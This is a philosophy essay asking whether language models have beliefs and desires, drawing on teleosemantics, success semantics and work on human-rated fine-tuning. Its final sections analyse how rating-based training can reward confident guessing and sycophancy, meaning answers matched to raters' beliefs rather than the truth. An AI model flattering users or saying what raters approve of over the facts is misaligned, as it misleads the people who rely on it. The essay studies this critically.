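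Papineau's account fits better. The network's inner structure exists because of its effect on the loss, even though gradient descent doesn't breed many networks and discard the worst. Goldstein and Levinstein also think training is selective in the required sense. If this is right, the network's purpose is to give the next token a high probability.

But having a purpose isn't enough to have a desire. A heart's purpose is to pump blood, but it doesn't want to pump it. On Papineau's account, desires steer an animal's behaviour towards whichever result suits it now, and they vary because it needs water at one time and warmth at another. In pretraining, the same result is suitable at every step. A desire for that result would serve no function, because the whole network can be organised around producing it, as the heart is organised around pumping.

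A purpose can give states content even without a desire. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, uses the example of vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. The eagle call makes other monkeys look up, which helps them survive if there is an eagle. So the call means that there is an eagle, even if passing clouds set it off more often than eagles do. By the same reasoning, the state that makes "Canberra" likely represents whatever must be true for that output to serve its purpose. If the purpose is a low loss, what must be true is that the next word is "Canberra". The selection account can therefore give a pretrained model representations without desires, but when applied this way, it again gives them content about text.

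### Wanting to predict

Having this purpose doesn't mean that a network wants to predict well. Papineau's discussion of evolution shows why. Natural selection favoured whatever led our ancestors to pass on their genes, but it gave us desires for warmth, sex and chocolate ice cream. Papineau imagines "super-rational" beings who choose every action with the sole aim of passing on their genes. We can tell that we aren't like them because we keep eating chocolate even when we know that it does nothing for our reproductive success.

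Alex Turner made a similar argument about reinforcement learning in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, and each press strengthens the computations the robot has just carried out. Those computations were about rubbish and bins, so training makes the robot better at noticing rubbish and picking it up. The robot doesn't need to represent the button for this to happen, let alone want it pressed. Turner concluded that reward shapes a network's thinking and that we shouldn't assume it will become the network's main goal.

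Critics have since pointed out that some programs do represent their reward. AlphaZero, for example, estimates its chance of winning and searches for moves that raise it. A network trained on many different tasks might also learn to pursue reward because reward is the only thing the tasks have in common. Researchers can test whether trained models do this. These replies show that a training target can become a goal, but not that it always does.

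Neither reply makes it likely that a pretrained model wants a low loss. The model doesn't try out several predictions and choose the one it expects to score best. It also has little use for a representation of its loss. To predict the word after "The capital of Australia is", it has to work out what the writer will say, and knowing that somebody will score the answer doesn't help. A predictor may not need a goal at all, whereas Turner's robot may have learned one its trainer didn't intend.

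There is also some evidence from behaviour. When a model generates text, it could make its own predictions almost perfect by repeating the same word. A system that wanted to predict accurately, by whatever means, would have a reason to do this, or at least to steer towards text that is easy to predict. But as we saw, Asvin G. and Lindsey found that pretrained models are about as uncertain when they continue their own text as when they read another model's, so they don't seem to do either.

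A defender could say that the model wants something narrower, to give the probabilities that suit human writing. This goal fits the model's behavior, but some goal fits any system's behavior. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, adds that attributing this goal to the model wouldn't help us predict what it does. To predict its next sentence, we would have to attribute to it an enormous number of detailed beliefs about sequences of words. We could say just as well that its designers built it to predict text, without attributing any desires to it.

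### The writers' desires

What people write depends on what they believe and want, so a text is easier to predict if one can infer its author's beliefs and desires. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) claims that language models sometimes form partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced a text, and that these representations affect what the model writes next in the way that an author's own beliefs and desires would.

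Andreas illustrates the idea with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements and a third believe another. The rest accept everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article consists of ten statements by a single author. He trained a small network on 10,000 such articles without information about who wrote each one.

The encyclopedia as a whole contradicted itself, but many of the articles the network wrote were consistent. About 31% fitted the first kind of author, 33% the second, and 36% only the third. Halfway through an article, a simple probe identified the kind of author from the network's activations 98% of the time. When Andreas started the network in the average state for articles by the first kind of author, it wrote that author's statements 89% of the time.

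These authors have beliefs but no aims, so we can learn little about desires from the experiment. Andreas also describes a 2017 study by Alec Radford and colleagues that is more relevant to desires. They trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews and found one neuron that tracked whether the reviewer was praising or complaining. They could tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones with 92% accuracy using this neuron alone. They could also make the network write a positive or a negative review by holding the neuron at a high or low value. An intention to complain is the kind of thing that desires lead to, though it is not quite a desire itself.

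If such states were the model's own desires, they could give it beliefs about the world. Suppose a model is continuing a letter that tells a friend how to get to the station. The writer wants her friend to catch a train, and the model may have one state that corresponds to this desire and another that corresponds to her belief about where the station is. Together these states produce "turn left at the church". This helps her friend catch the train only if the station is to the left, so the success condition is a fact about the station.

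Andreas attributes these states only to the individuals the model is modelling at the time, not to the model as a whole. He writes that its training text comes from people who disagree, so we shouldn't expect the whole model to have a belief about anything.

The way these states function supports his view. In training, the model would have the same states while predicting the letter, although no friend would ever read its predictions. If the next page is a reply from somebody who never travels by train, the first writer's desire stops influencing the output even though nothing has satisfied it. In a scene between a burglar and a policeman, the model has to represent two opposed desires at once.

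A novelist also represents what a burglar wants without wanting to rob anyone. We can separate her desires from the burglar's because she has her own, such as wanting to finish the chapter. If a pretrained model has no desire of its own to continue the text, the comparison is incomplete, and one could say that the character is the only agent present. Even then, the character's desires explain only the text in which the character appears, so if we attribute them to the model, we will make bad predictions about its next text.

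### How to decide

If a pretrained model wants neither to predict nor what its characters want, perhaps it wants nothing. Frankish starts by assuming that a model lacks the desires behind ordinary conversation, such as wanting to inform or warn somebody. People have these desires because they are social animals with needs they can't meet alone, while a language model has no needs. Other evidence might persuade us that a model has desires, depending partly on what we think a desire is.

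Interpretationists, such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, think that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them is a good enough way to explain and predict what it does. As Goldstein and Levinstein summarize the view, a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever has to be true for the actions to promote them. The view is very close to success semantics, except that it doesn't require separate internal states. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) stress in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that the view allows even very simple creatures to have beliefs and desires, whether or not they are conscious or intelligent.

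Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, require an internal state that represents something and has the right effects on the rest of the system, and they can look for that state inside the network. Goldstein and Levinstein think this makes the representationalists' question easier to answer, because researchers can inspect every number in a language model, while evidence from its behaviour is still limited. But a representation counts as a belief only if it guides action together with something like a desire, so representationalists can't ignore behaviour either.

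On both views, the system's outputs have to be stable enough to look like attempts to achieve something. The evidence Goldstein and Levinstein discuss comes mostly from chat models. In a 2024 study by Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues, models played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. The GPT-3 version of ChatGPT tended to offer more if it had previously played the responder. The GPT-4 version offered the same either way, but it asked for less as responder if it had previously played the proposer.

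Goldstein and Levinstein think this suggests that models can plan around other players. The behaviour depends on more than the current move, but people probably also become more generous after playing the other role, and a model could reproduce that pattern without any interest in the money. More recent programs that use language models to write software are better evidence. They break a task into parts, run tests and change their plans when the tests fail, which is hard to describe without mentioning goals.

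A small change in the wording of a prompt can make a model behave very differently. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. They suggest two possible replies. Each conversation might involve a different agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or the model might have a single constant goal, such as pleasing the user, that leads to different behaviour in different conversations. They conclude that the data don't settle whether language models have the necessary dispositions to act.

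I think the case is weaker for pretrained models than their verdict suggests. Such a model will continue a chess game, a poem or either side of a quarrel, and the only constant is that it continues the text. One could also say here that each text has its own agent, but that amounts to attributing the desires to Andreas's characters rather than to the model.

### Arguing from answers

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT has beliefs, desires and the rest of a mind, without relying on any theory of what a belief is. They start from the observation that when somebody asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. They then argue that understanding and answering are connected to other mental states. To answer a question, for instance, one normally has to have a view about it and want to respond.

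Like Millière and Buckner, they reject the objection that ChatGPT is just a text predictor. A van Gogh painting is pigment suspended in oil, but it isn't *just* that. They also deny that ChatGPT's blunders show it has no mind, since small children give irrelevant answers and make things up too. Both replies are sound, but they only remove reasons for doubt. The evidence that ChatGPT has desires has to come from the observation that it answers questions.

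Frankish reasons in the opposite direction. He agrees that people assert things and give advice because they want to communicate something. But he finds no basis for attributing such desires to a chatbot, so he concludes that it doesn't really assert or advise. The dispute is about whether it is more certain that the chatbot answers or that it has no desire to communicate. Anyone who already doubts that it has this desire can describe its output more cautiously, as text that would be an answer if a person had written it.

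Frankish attributes beliefs to chatbots, but only one desire. He asked ChatGPT where Balzac was married, where the bride was that day, and which town a fan of Balzac should visit to see where he married. Each time, ChatGPT answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. He thinks the only practical way to predict such answers is to attribute to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac was married there. To explain why it says anything, he adds the desire to play what he calls the chat game, which requires replies that are informative, truthful, relevant and clear. He therefore calls chatbots "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt".

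For success semantics, one desire might be enough to settle what many beliefs are about. If the game requires true replies, then saying "Berdychiv" succeeds only if Balzac was married there, so the belief is about Balzac. But a pretrained model doesn't follow the rule that replies must be true. When it continues a page by a careless biographer, the best continuation may name the wrong town.

Even Cappelen and Dever's observation often doesn't hold for a pretrained model, because the model may not answer the question at all. Their argument is most plausible for the chat models they discuss, and it gives little reason to think that pretraining alone produces desires.

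### Letting the prompt supply the goal

Perhaps a theory could attribute beliefs to a model without attributing desires to it if someone else stated the goal in the prompt. A state's truth condition would then be whatever guarantees, for any such goal, that the output the state and the prompt together cause will achieve it.

Suppose one user wants to send a parcel to the Australian parliament, and the model writes "Canberra" on the label. Another wants a holiday anywhere in Australia except the capital, and the model suggests Sydney. The outputs differ, but the fact that Canberra is the capital matters to both goals. If the capital moved before anybody had written about it, the parcel would go to the wrong city. Judging success by the users' goals therefore gives the model's internal state content about the world, which judging it by accurate prediction could not do. It would also give different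 contents to the states of two identical models if their users' communities meant different things by the same words, because the same prompt would state different goals.

The proposal solves Papineau's equation by letting the user supply one of the unknowns. It relies on what the user's words mean, so it can't explain how meaning arose in the first place. That is acceptable if we only want to know what a language model's states are about and are willing to take human desires for granted.

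A desire leads an agent to do whatever she believes will fulfill it, but a goal stated in a prompt doesn't affect a pretrained model this way. Suppose the prompt says, "He wanted the parcel to reach parliament but, as usual, he got the city wrong. On the label he wrote". The goal is the same as before, but a good continuation will name the wrong city. The model treats the sentence that states the goal as evidence about a writer, who may be competent or incompetent, so the desire still belongs to a character rather than the model.

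The fallback works better for models that follow instructions. Researchers can give such a model a decision problem and check whether its choices fit the beliefs it reports, as *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) does. Developers also build language agents, programs that store plans and goals in ordinary language and use a language model to decide what to do next. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that, on a wide range of theories, these systems can have beliefs and desires. If so, the desires belong to the whole program, including the stored goals, not to the pretrained model inside it.

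Goldstein and Levinstein worry that goals of this kind depend entirely on the user's instructions. That alone isn't a strong objection, because employees also get their tasks from other people. But an employee has her own reasons for doing what her employer asks, such as her wages. On Frankish's account, chatbots have a comparable reason, the desire to play the chat game, which remains when an instruction changes the game's rules for one conversation. If a model has no such desire, the parcel's arrival in Canberra satisfies only the sender's desire.

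## Can the success of people who act on a model's answers count as the model's own?

Even if the parcel's arrival satisfies only the sender, the model that wrote the label helped it arrive. People routinely ask a chat model a question, believe the answer and act on it. If their successes counted as the model's, a system that only writes text could have beliefs about cities and trains. We can use the term "borrowed success" for a user's success that is counted as the model's because the user relied on its answer.

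### What a conversation changes

A model's weights usually stay fixed while people talk to it, but its outputs have effects that they never had in pretraining. Suppose a user asks when the last train leaves, and the model gives "22:40" a probability of 0.6 and "23:10" a probability of 0.3 (treating each time as one token). In pretraining, these probabilities would only have been used to compute the loss. In a conversation, a program picks one of the times and shows it to the user, who never learns how probable the other was. The chosen time also becomes part of the model's next input. After writing "22:40", the model may recommend leaving the restaurant at 22:20, but it would have based its advice on 23:10 just as readily if the program had picked that time. The user may then follow this advice and walk to the station.

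Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, distinguishes the bare model, which only continues text, from the system that developers build around it to hold conversations. In his example, Alice asks which country is south of Rwanda. In written text, an answer seldom comes straight after its question, except in works such as plays and film scripts. The system therefore starts with a hidden introduction that presents the text as a conversation between a user and a knowledgeable AI agent, then adds Alice's question. The model continues the script, and Alice sees only the next line, which names Burundi.

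Shanahan denies that the bare model knows this fact about Burundi, because knowing which words are likely to come next is different from knowing a fact. We can know that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", even though "twinkle twinkle little" doesn't state a fact that anyone could know. He thinks it makes sense to ask whether the whole system has beliefs, but for a simple question-answering system his answer is no.

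The nursery rhyme shows that predicting words needn't involve any fact, but predicting "Burundi" may still involve one. The distinction between the bare model and the whole system still matters for borrowed success, which depends on the whole system. The bare model produces only probabilities, while people need an answer they can act on, such as a train time.

### The last train

A traveller is having dinner with friends and asks a chat model when the last train home leaves. The model answers "22:40". She wants to stay as long as possible and still get home, so she reaches the platform at 22:38 and catches the train. She would have been stranded if the last train had left earlier, and would have left dinner sooner than she needed to if it had left later. Leaving aside other obstacles, her plan succeeds if and only if the last train leaves at 22:40, which is what the model answered.

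Other users might act on the same answer for different purposes. A taxi driver wants to be outside the station when people start to miss the last train, and a porter wants to lock the gates once it has gone. To succeed, they all need the train to leave at 22:40. If it left at 22:25, they would all fail, even if every website listed 22:40. Their success therefore depends on when the train leaves, not on what is written about it.

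This condition fixes the content of the traveller's belief, because her belief and desire together cause her action, as Whyte's principle requires. The state inside the model that led to "22:40" also helped to cause her trip, but so did the cable that carried the answer to her phone. Something can help to cause a success without having a belief about what made it possible.

### Signs and the people who use them

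The case for giving the model more credit than the cable starts with Ramsey's closing remark that a sentence's meaning is defined by the actions that asserting it would lead to. He probably meant the speaker's own actions, but his wording also fits a listener's.

Later philosophers developed this idea into a theory of signals. *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020) traces the theory to David Lewis's 1969 book *Convention*, which discusses the lantern code of the American Revolution, in which one lantern meant that soldiers were coming by land and two meant that they were coming by sea. Lewis modelled such codes as pairs of behaviours, one for making signs and one for interpreting them. Two lanterns have their meaning because the lookout hangs two when soldiers are coming by sea, and because the people who see two prepare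 for soldiers to arrive that way.

Ruth Millikan gave the people who respond to a sign, whom she calls its consumers, the main part in settling what it means. Papineau sets out her idea as a scheme. Here it is with the train filled in:

- A consumer responds to a sign with some behaviour. The traveller reads "22:40" and arrives at 22:38.
- The behaviour serves an end, in this case a long evening and a night at home.
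- The sign represents whatever condition ensures that the behaviour achieves the end. Here, the last train leaves at 22:40.

It doesn't matter what made the producer send the sign, as with the vervet monkeys' false alarms. The consumer's use also determines what kind of sign it is. Millikan (1995) points out in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that the same list can tell a shopper what to put in a bag or record what is already there. If the list and the bag don't match, the shopper has made a mistake in the first case, and the list is wrong in the second. Similarly, a traveller uses "last train 22:40" as a description of the service, while the driver uses it as an order.

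This makes a good case that the model's *sentence* is about the train. It doesn't yet show that the state that produced the sentence is about the train, because the traveller never uses that state. On the same theory, the content of a monkey's brain state depends on how the monkey's own motor system uses it. In a language model, the rest of the network uses the state and turns it into words. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also emphasises the downstream parts of a system that use a representation, and concludes that we have to study a model's mechanisms to find out what it represents.

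One could try to connect the two uses in a chain. Papineau describes a mechanism in the visual system that detects edges and passes its results to another mechanism, which identifies the objects in view. The detector's states are about edges because the second mechanism uses them in ways that suit edges. By analogy, a state in the model is about the train if the layers that use it have the job of writing true sentences about trains, but about text if their job is only to write likely text. The layers can't have got either job from the traveller's pleasant evening, because it came after training had finished.

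### A timetable does just as well

If the traveller had read "22:40" on a printed timetable, she would have caught the same train for the same reason, yet nobody thinks the timetable believes anything. Shanahan makes this point about Wikipedia, which contains the fact about Burundi but knows it only figuratively. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* compares ChatGPT to a thermostat whose display reads 70.3°F. The thermostat has no intentions, but its reading is true because its designers built it to display true temperatures. The essay argues that ChatGPT's sentences are true or false for the same reason, so their truth is no reason to attribute beliefs to it.

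Unlike a timetable, a model writes sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald ask whether this makes it more like a librarian than a library. They first defend the library view, which they base on the psychologist Alison Gopnik's idea that language models are a cultural technology, like printing. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare still refers to Shakespeare, even if the page blew into the copier by accident, because the copy comes from words that an author wrote.

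New sentences can inherit their meaning too. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a program that replaces every name in a sentence with another name from its database. It might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is false but meaningful, because its words come from meaningful originals and the program preserves the sentence's structure. They think a modern language model does something similar. It writes intelligible text because its training text was intelligible, and if developers had trained it on gibberish, it would produce gibberish.

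New sentences alone don't distinguish a model from a timetable, because a journey planner also puts together itineraries that nobody has printed before. Lederman and Mahowald look instead at new names. They asked ChatGPT to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and give some facts. It wrote that "Marion Starlight" played a critical role in the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, though no text in the training data used it for him. A model could also draw a new picture out of keyboard characters and name its parts.

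They consider four human sources for the reference of such names and find a problem with each.

| Possible source of the reference | Their objection |
|---|---|
| The people whose ratings trained the model | Models without this training can probably do the task too |
| The model's creators, who can intend its outputs to refer, as a thermometer's maker does | Another team might build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are |
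| The user who wrote the prompt | A random process could produce the same prompt |
| The reader | Readers can also learn from things that aren't language |

Lederman and Mahowald illustrate the last objection with a frog that evolved to croak only on nights before rain, and whose croak sounds like "rain". A listener could learn about the weather from the croak, but the frog isn't speaking English. If the model instead had beliefs, desires and intentions, it could intend "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre. They count this as some evidence that models have such states.

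The evidence is weak, because Millikan's theory can distinguish the frog's croak from a model's words. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* explains that the producer and consumer of a sign must have evolved together, so that each normally depends on the other to do its job. The croak doesn't meet this condition, since the frog would croak in the same way if nobody ever brought in their washing. But English speakers have kept using the word "rain" partly because other people respond to it usefully, and a model's words come from that history. Even a new name like "Marion Starlight" relies on the very old practice of introducing a name and then describing its bearer. A reader who knows the practice can work out whose portrait to look for, so the name can refer to Robespierre even if the model intends nothing.

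Lederman and Mahowald have a better way to separate the model from the timetable, which doesn't rely on names. They ask whether attributing beliefs gives predictions that are accurate, cover many situations and are easy to work out. If we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it may output that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. We could predict this from the model's weights, but it is far easier to predict it by attributing to the model the belief that Lu is a professor. If we say it believes the last train leaves at 22:40, we can predict how it will answer both the taxi driver and the porter. Attributing beliefs to a timetable wouldn't help us predict anything.

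This is a real difference, but it doesn't settle what the belief is about, because the belief that railway websites list 22:40 would lead to the same answers.

### Meaningful words without a belief

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model's outputs don't mean anything. They imagine Sita, who answers a question about Jackson Heights and New York University. Her beliefs about these places and her desire to answer sincerely lead her to assert something. They think a model has no such states behind its words. In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) largely agrees with them about what pretraining gives a model but rejects their conclusion that its words are meaningless. He thinks we should apply theories of how words get their meaning, as well as theories of how mental states get theirs.

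One such theory is Gareth Evans's account of names. A community keeps a name tied to a thing because some of its members, whom Evans calls producers, can recognise the thing and add to what people know about it. Everyone else is a consumer of the name and relies on information already in circulation. (Evans's consumers use a name, while Millikan's respond to signs.) We are all consumers of the name "Aristotle", and we still use it to refer to Aristotle. Grindrod argues that a language model is a consumer of every name it uses. It can use the name of the traveller's station, but it depends on people who have been there.

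Evans also thought that a speaker must intend to take part in the practice of using a name. Grindrod has to drop this requirement, which leaves a problem when a name has more than one bearer. If two towns share a name, a person's intention could settle which one she means, but a model may have no such intention. Grindrod suggests that the conversation that follows might settle it. This is plausible when the traveller has already mentioned where she lives, but less so when a model produces a single sentence that nobody follows up.

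He also applies Millikan's theory, on which people keep using an expression because it serves both speakers and hearers. According to *Conventions and belief-desire psychology*, the function of a descriptive statement in her theory is to cause a true belief in the hearer. An ant that happens to trace "Nero played while Rome burned" in the sand has written nothing meaningful, because the history of how people have used those words played no part in what it did. A language model's training, in contrast, makes it sensitive to the circumstances in which people have used each word. That sensitivity is part of why it writes a word on a particular occasion, so the model's use of the word belongs to the word's history.

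If Grindrod is right, "The last train leaves at 22:40" has the function of giving the traveller a true belief about a train, whether or not the model believes it. The sentence gets this function from how generations of English speakers have used the language. We can then explain her success by the sentence's meaning and her own belief, without treating the model's internal state as a belief.

### When a missed train changes the model

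The success of people who act on a model's answers can count as the model's own only if something connects that success to the model's states. A natural condition is that users' successes and failures must change the states that produce the answers.

The theory of function gives us a reason to accept this condition. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes the philosopher Nicholas Shea's view, which is close to Papineau's, that the success conditions of a behaviour depend on what caused the behaviour to persist. On this view, the traveller's success is also the model's if the model answers as it does because such answers have worked well for travellers.

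The condition also helps us choose between text content and world content. Suppose again that every website lists 22:40 but the last train leaves at 22:25. If the model changed in response to people missing the train, it would come to answer "22:25", even though everything written said otherwise. Its state would then track when the train leaves rather than what careful writers say about it.

But passengers' failures can change a printed timetable too, if they complain and a clerk finds out the correct time and prints a new copy. The failures change the timetable by changing what the clerk believes. If an engineer corrected a model by typing in the right time, the correction would likewise depend on the engineer's belief. So for people's success to count as the model's own, we should require that their failures change the model's state without anyone supplying the answer.

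The change must also spread to other answers that depend on the same fact, such as when to order a taxi. Otherwise, a device as simple as a sign would qualify, even though it has at most something like the chicken's single habit. The sign could move its displayed time five minutes earlier whenever enough passengers pressed a button to report that they had missed the train.

A person can meet the condition without learning whether her advice worked. A woman who tells a stranger when the last train leaves will probably never hear whether he caught it, but she still believes what she said. Her belief doesn't depend on his success, because she would act on it if she wanted to catch the train herself. The model doesn't have to keep learning either. Somebody who can no longer form memories keeps her old beliefs, and a model with fixed weights could likewise keep states that earlier outcomes had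 shaped.

A model that met the condition would also have something closer to a desire than a pretrained model has, because the suitable result would vary between users, and the same state about the train would serve all their goals. This doesn't prove that the model wants anything, so I would treat the condition as necessary for counting users' success as the model's own, but not as sufficient for belief.

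| System | What changes its answers | Does a missed train change them? |
|---|---|---|
| Printed timetable | A clerk prints a new one | Only through the clerk |
| Live departure board | Signals from the railway | No |
| Chat model with fixed weights | Whatever is in the conversation | Only if the traveller reports it, and usually only in that conversation |
| Model trained on whether travellers caught their trains | The outcomes | Yes, for later users too |

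The departure board shows how this condition differs from Shanahan's. He holds that a system can have beliefs about our world only if it can update them in response to evidence from that world. He finds it more tempting to attribute beliefs to a system that regularly consults Wikipedia and edits its model to match, though he still advises caution. A chat model that looks up live departures will give better answers. But the board also updates on evidence, and the traveller's success makes no more difference to the board than to a printed timetable.

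Shanahan imagines a system that comes closer to meeting the condition. It makes claims about a picture, checks them, perhaps by asking a person, and then trains its language model not to repeat the false ones. He thinks talking about belief would perhaps be less problematic for such a system.

A chat model can meet part of the condition within one conversation. If the traveller writes from the platform that the train has already gone, her message becomes part of the input, and the model may revise both the time and its advice about taxis. A program that saves notes could carry the correction into her next conversation. But a single complaint doesn't explain why the model had a state about the train. Her success could help explain that only if it affected training.

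Some developers train models on feedback from their users, as Shanahan notes. This meets the condition only if the feedback depends on what happened when users acted on the answers. A traveller who marks the answer as helpful while she is still at the restaurant doesn't yet know when the train leaves, so her rating can't depend on whether she catches it.

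## Does training on human ratings tie the model's states to the world?

The traveller who marks an answer as helpful while she is still at the restaurant can only rate how it reads. But developers collect many ratings, and some raters check what they read. If true answers earn better ratings on the whole, training on human ratings might select a model's states for being right about trains and capital cities, which pretraining doesn't do.

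### From preferences to a policy

As we saw, the reward comes from a second model, which developers train to predict which of two answers people prefer. This reward model gives every answer a number r, and developers assume that the chance of a rater picking answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between the two numbers:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. If the two numbers are equal, raters are equally likely to prefer either answer. If 80% of raters prefer A, the difference is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. Training minimizes cross-entropy loss on raters' choices instead of tokens, so the reward model does best when it matches how often people prefer each answer, whatever their reasons.

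The chat model then learns to write answers with a high r, minus a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the model gave to an answer y before this stage, and π(y) the probability it gives now. Training tries to make the following as large as possible:

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty on that divergence. Without the penalty, training could lead the model to produce strange text that the reward model happens to score highly.

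We can work out the best policy exactly. Let π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. If we solve this for r(y) and put the result into the expression above, it becomes

β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π*(y)).

Only the second term depends on the policy, and a divergence is never negative, so the optimal policy is π*.

For any two answers A and B, training to the optimum multiplies the model's starting odds of writing A rather than B by e^((r_A − r_B)/β), which is the raters' odds of preferring A, raised to the power 1/β. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer agreeable answers to blunt ones, so their odds are 1.5, and that β is 0.1. The model's odds of writing the agreeable answer then rise by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If the two answers started out equally likely, the model would end up writing the agreeable one 98% of the time. Real training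 stops short of the optimum but moves the model in this direction, so even a mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model.

### A function that concerns the world

Some philosophers think that training of this kind can make a model's states be about things outside language. Patrick Butlin laid the groundwork in 2021, before chat models were in wide use, by arguing that what a system's states represent depends on what the system is for. A medical chatbot whose job is to diagnose patients does it well if it represents their symptoms accurately, so its states can be about rashes even though it receives only text. GPT-3's job was to continue text, so Butlin concluded that it represents the word "rash" but not rashes. Using GPT-3 in a clinic wouldn't change this, because on his view a use gives a device's states content only if that use influenced how the device was made.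 For the same reason, a user's success in acting on a model's output doesn't by itself give the model's states content.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argued that some language models have states with a meaning of their own, and singled out those trained on human ratings. The published version (2026) sets two conditions for a state to be about something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Language models can meet the first condition indirectly, because the people who wrote their training text live in the world and describe it.

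For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière's "most straightforward" argument appeals to fine-tuning, in which developers further train chat models to be helpful, harmless and factually accurate. If this training selects states because they help the model give accurate answers, then whether those states succeed depends on how the world is. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue "more tentatively" that predicting text may sometimes be enough by itself, mainly in formally constrained domains such as board games. They also say a system can have states with content without having a mind, so their conclusion is weaker than the claim that chat models have beliefs.

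Søgaard objects that on such views two identical models could differ in meaning. If a pretrained model were already so good that fine-tuning changed none of its weights, its states would still start to refer to the world. He adds that developers constantly copy models, so some copies would understand language and others wouldn't, depending on their histories.

The copies pose little problem. A copy is the way it is because of how the original was trained, just as a chick's heart has its function because of what hearts did for the chick's ancestors. The unchanged model is a stranger case, but the ratings still help explain why it stayed the same, because training would have altered it if its answers had scored badly.

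Grindrod objects for a different reason. Pretraining is what makes language models impressive, and he finds it odd that a marginal adjustment afterwards should decide whether their states are about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that how impressive a system is and whether its states are about anything are separate questions, since quite simple animals have states that are about things. That seems right, but their main argument depends on the ratings selecting for accuracy, and raters can only select for what they believe is accurate.

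### What guarantees approval

Suppose a rater compares two answers about when the last train leaves, "22:40" and "22:25". She picks "22:40" because the railway's website lists that time. If the website is out of date and the train leaves at 22:25, she still picks "22:40" and the model gets the same reward. If a high reward counts as success, an answer is guaranteed to succeed when people like her would approve of it. By Whyte's principle in its strict form, the state behind the answer is therefore about what raters would approve of.

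This problem resembles the earlier one about careful writers, and the looser version of the theory again helps a little. Blackburn asks what explains a success that isn't accidental. If raters do the multiplication themselves, the fact that 1241 × 123 is 152,643 explains why they approve of that answer. Likewise, the departure time explains their approval if they have an up-to-date timetable. Where raters can tell what is true, training could preserve a state in the model because that state is right about the world.

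The comparison with animals fails when raters can't tell whether an answer is true. Evolution never rewarded frogs for snapping at lead pellets as such, because a pellet doesn't feed them, but training rewards a model as much for misleading such a rater as for informing her.

Raters often can't tell whether an answer is true. Goodfire, an AI research company, notes that checking a claim about somebody's biography takes an expert or a language model with web search, and that both are too slow and costly to supply rewards at the scale reinforcement learning requires. Mitchell writes in a dissertation on language models that annotators will often prefer a more eloquent answer to a more factual one.

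### Raters who are right four times in five

Suppose a chat model faces 100 questions. It knows the answers to 60 and can only guess at the other 40, where each guess has a one in four chance of being right. Raters give 1 point to an answer that looks right and 0 to one that looks wrong. They like confident answers, so "I don't know" earns only 0.3. They judge each answer correctly 80% of the time, so a true answer earns 0.8 points on average and a false one 0.2.

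| Policy | Points if raters are always right | Points if raters are right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the 60, admit ignorance on the 40 | 60 + 12 = 72 | 48 + 12 = 60 |
| Answer all 100, guessing on the 40 | 60 + 10 = 70 | 48 + 14 = 62 |

With perfect raters, admitting ignorance scores higher than a guess that has a 25% chance of being right. If the raters are right only 80% of the time, the guess scores higher, because it earns an average of 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35 points, compared with 0.3 for admitting ignorance. Guessing then scores higher whenever the chance of being right is above one in six, rather than above 30% as with perfect raters.

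On the 60 questions the model can answer, though, a true answer still earns four times as much reward as a false one. Random mistakes by raters make the training signal noisier but don't change which answer it rewards more, so the case for world content doesn't depend on raters being perfect.

This does require the raters' mistakes to be independent of the subject. Suppose instead that the raters are reliably right about 80 of 100 questions and share a misconception about the other 20, and that the model has learned both the facts and what people believe about them. It earns 80 points if it always gives the true answer and 100 if it always says what the raters believe. Training therefore favors the second policy, and the states that drive it are useful because they track the raters' opinions. The model might still represent the facts, since they are a good guide to those opinions on most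 questions, but training would teach it to ignore them whenever the two conflict.

### Evidence that approval and truth come apart

In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues studied sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with users or flattering them regardless of the facts. They found that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them over a correct one, and that reward models trained on people's choices sometimes score such answers higher too.

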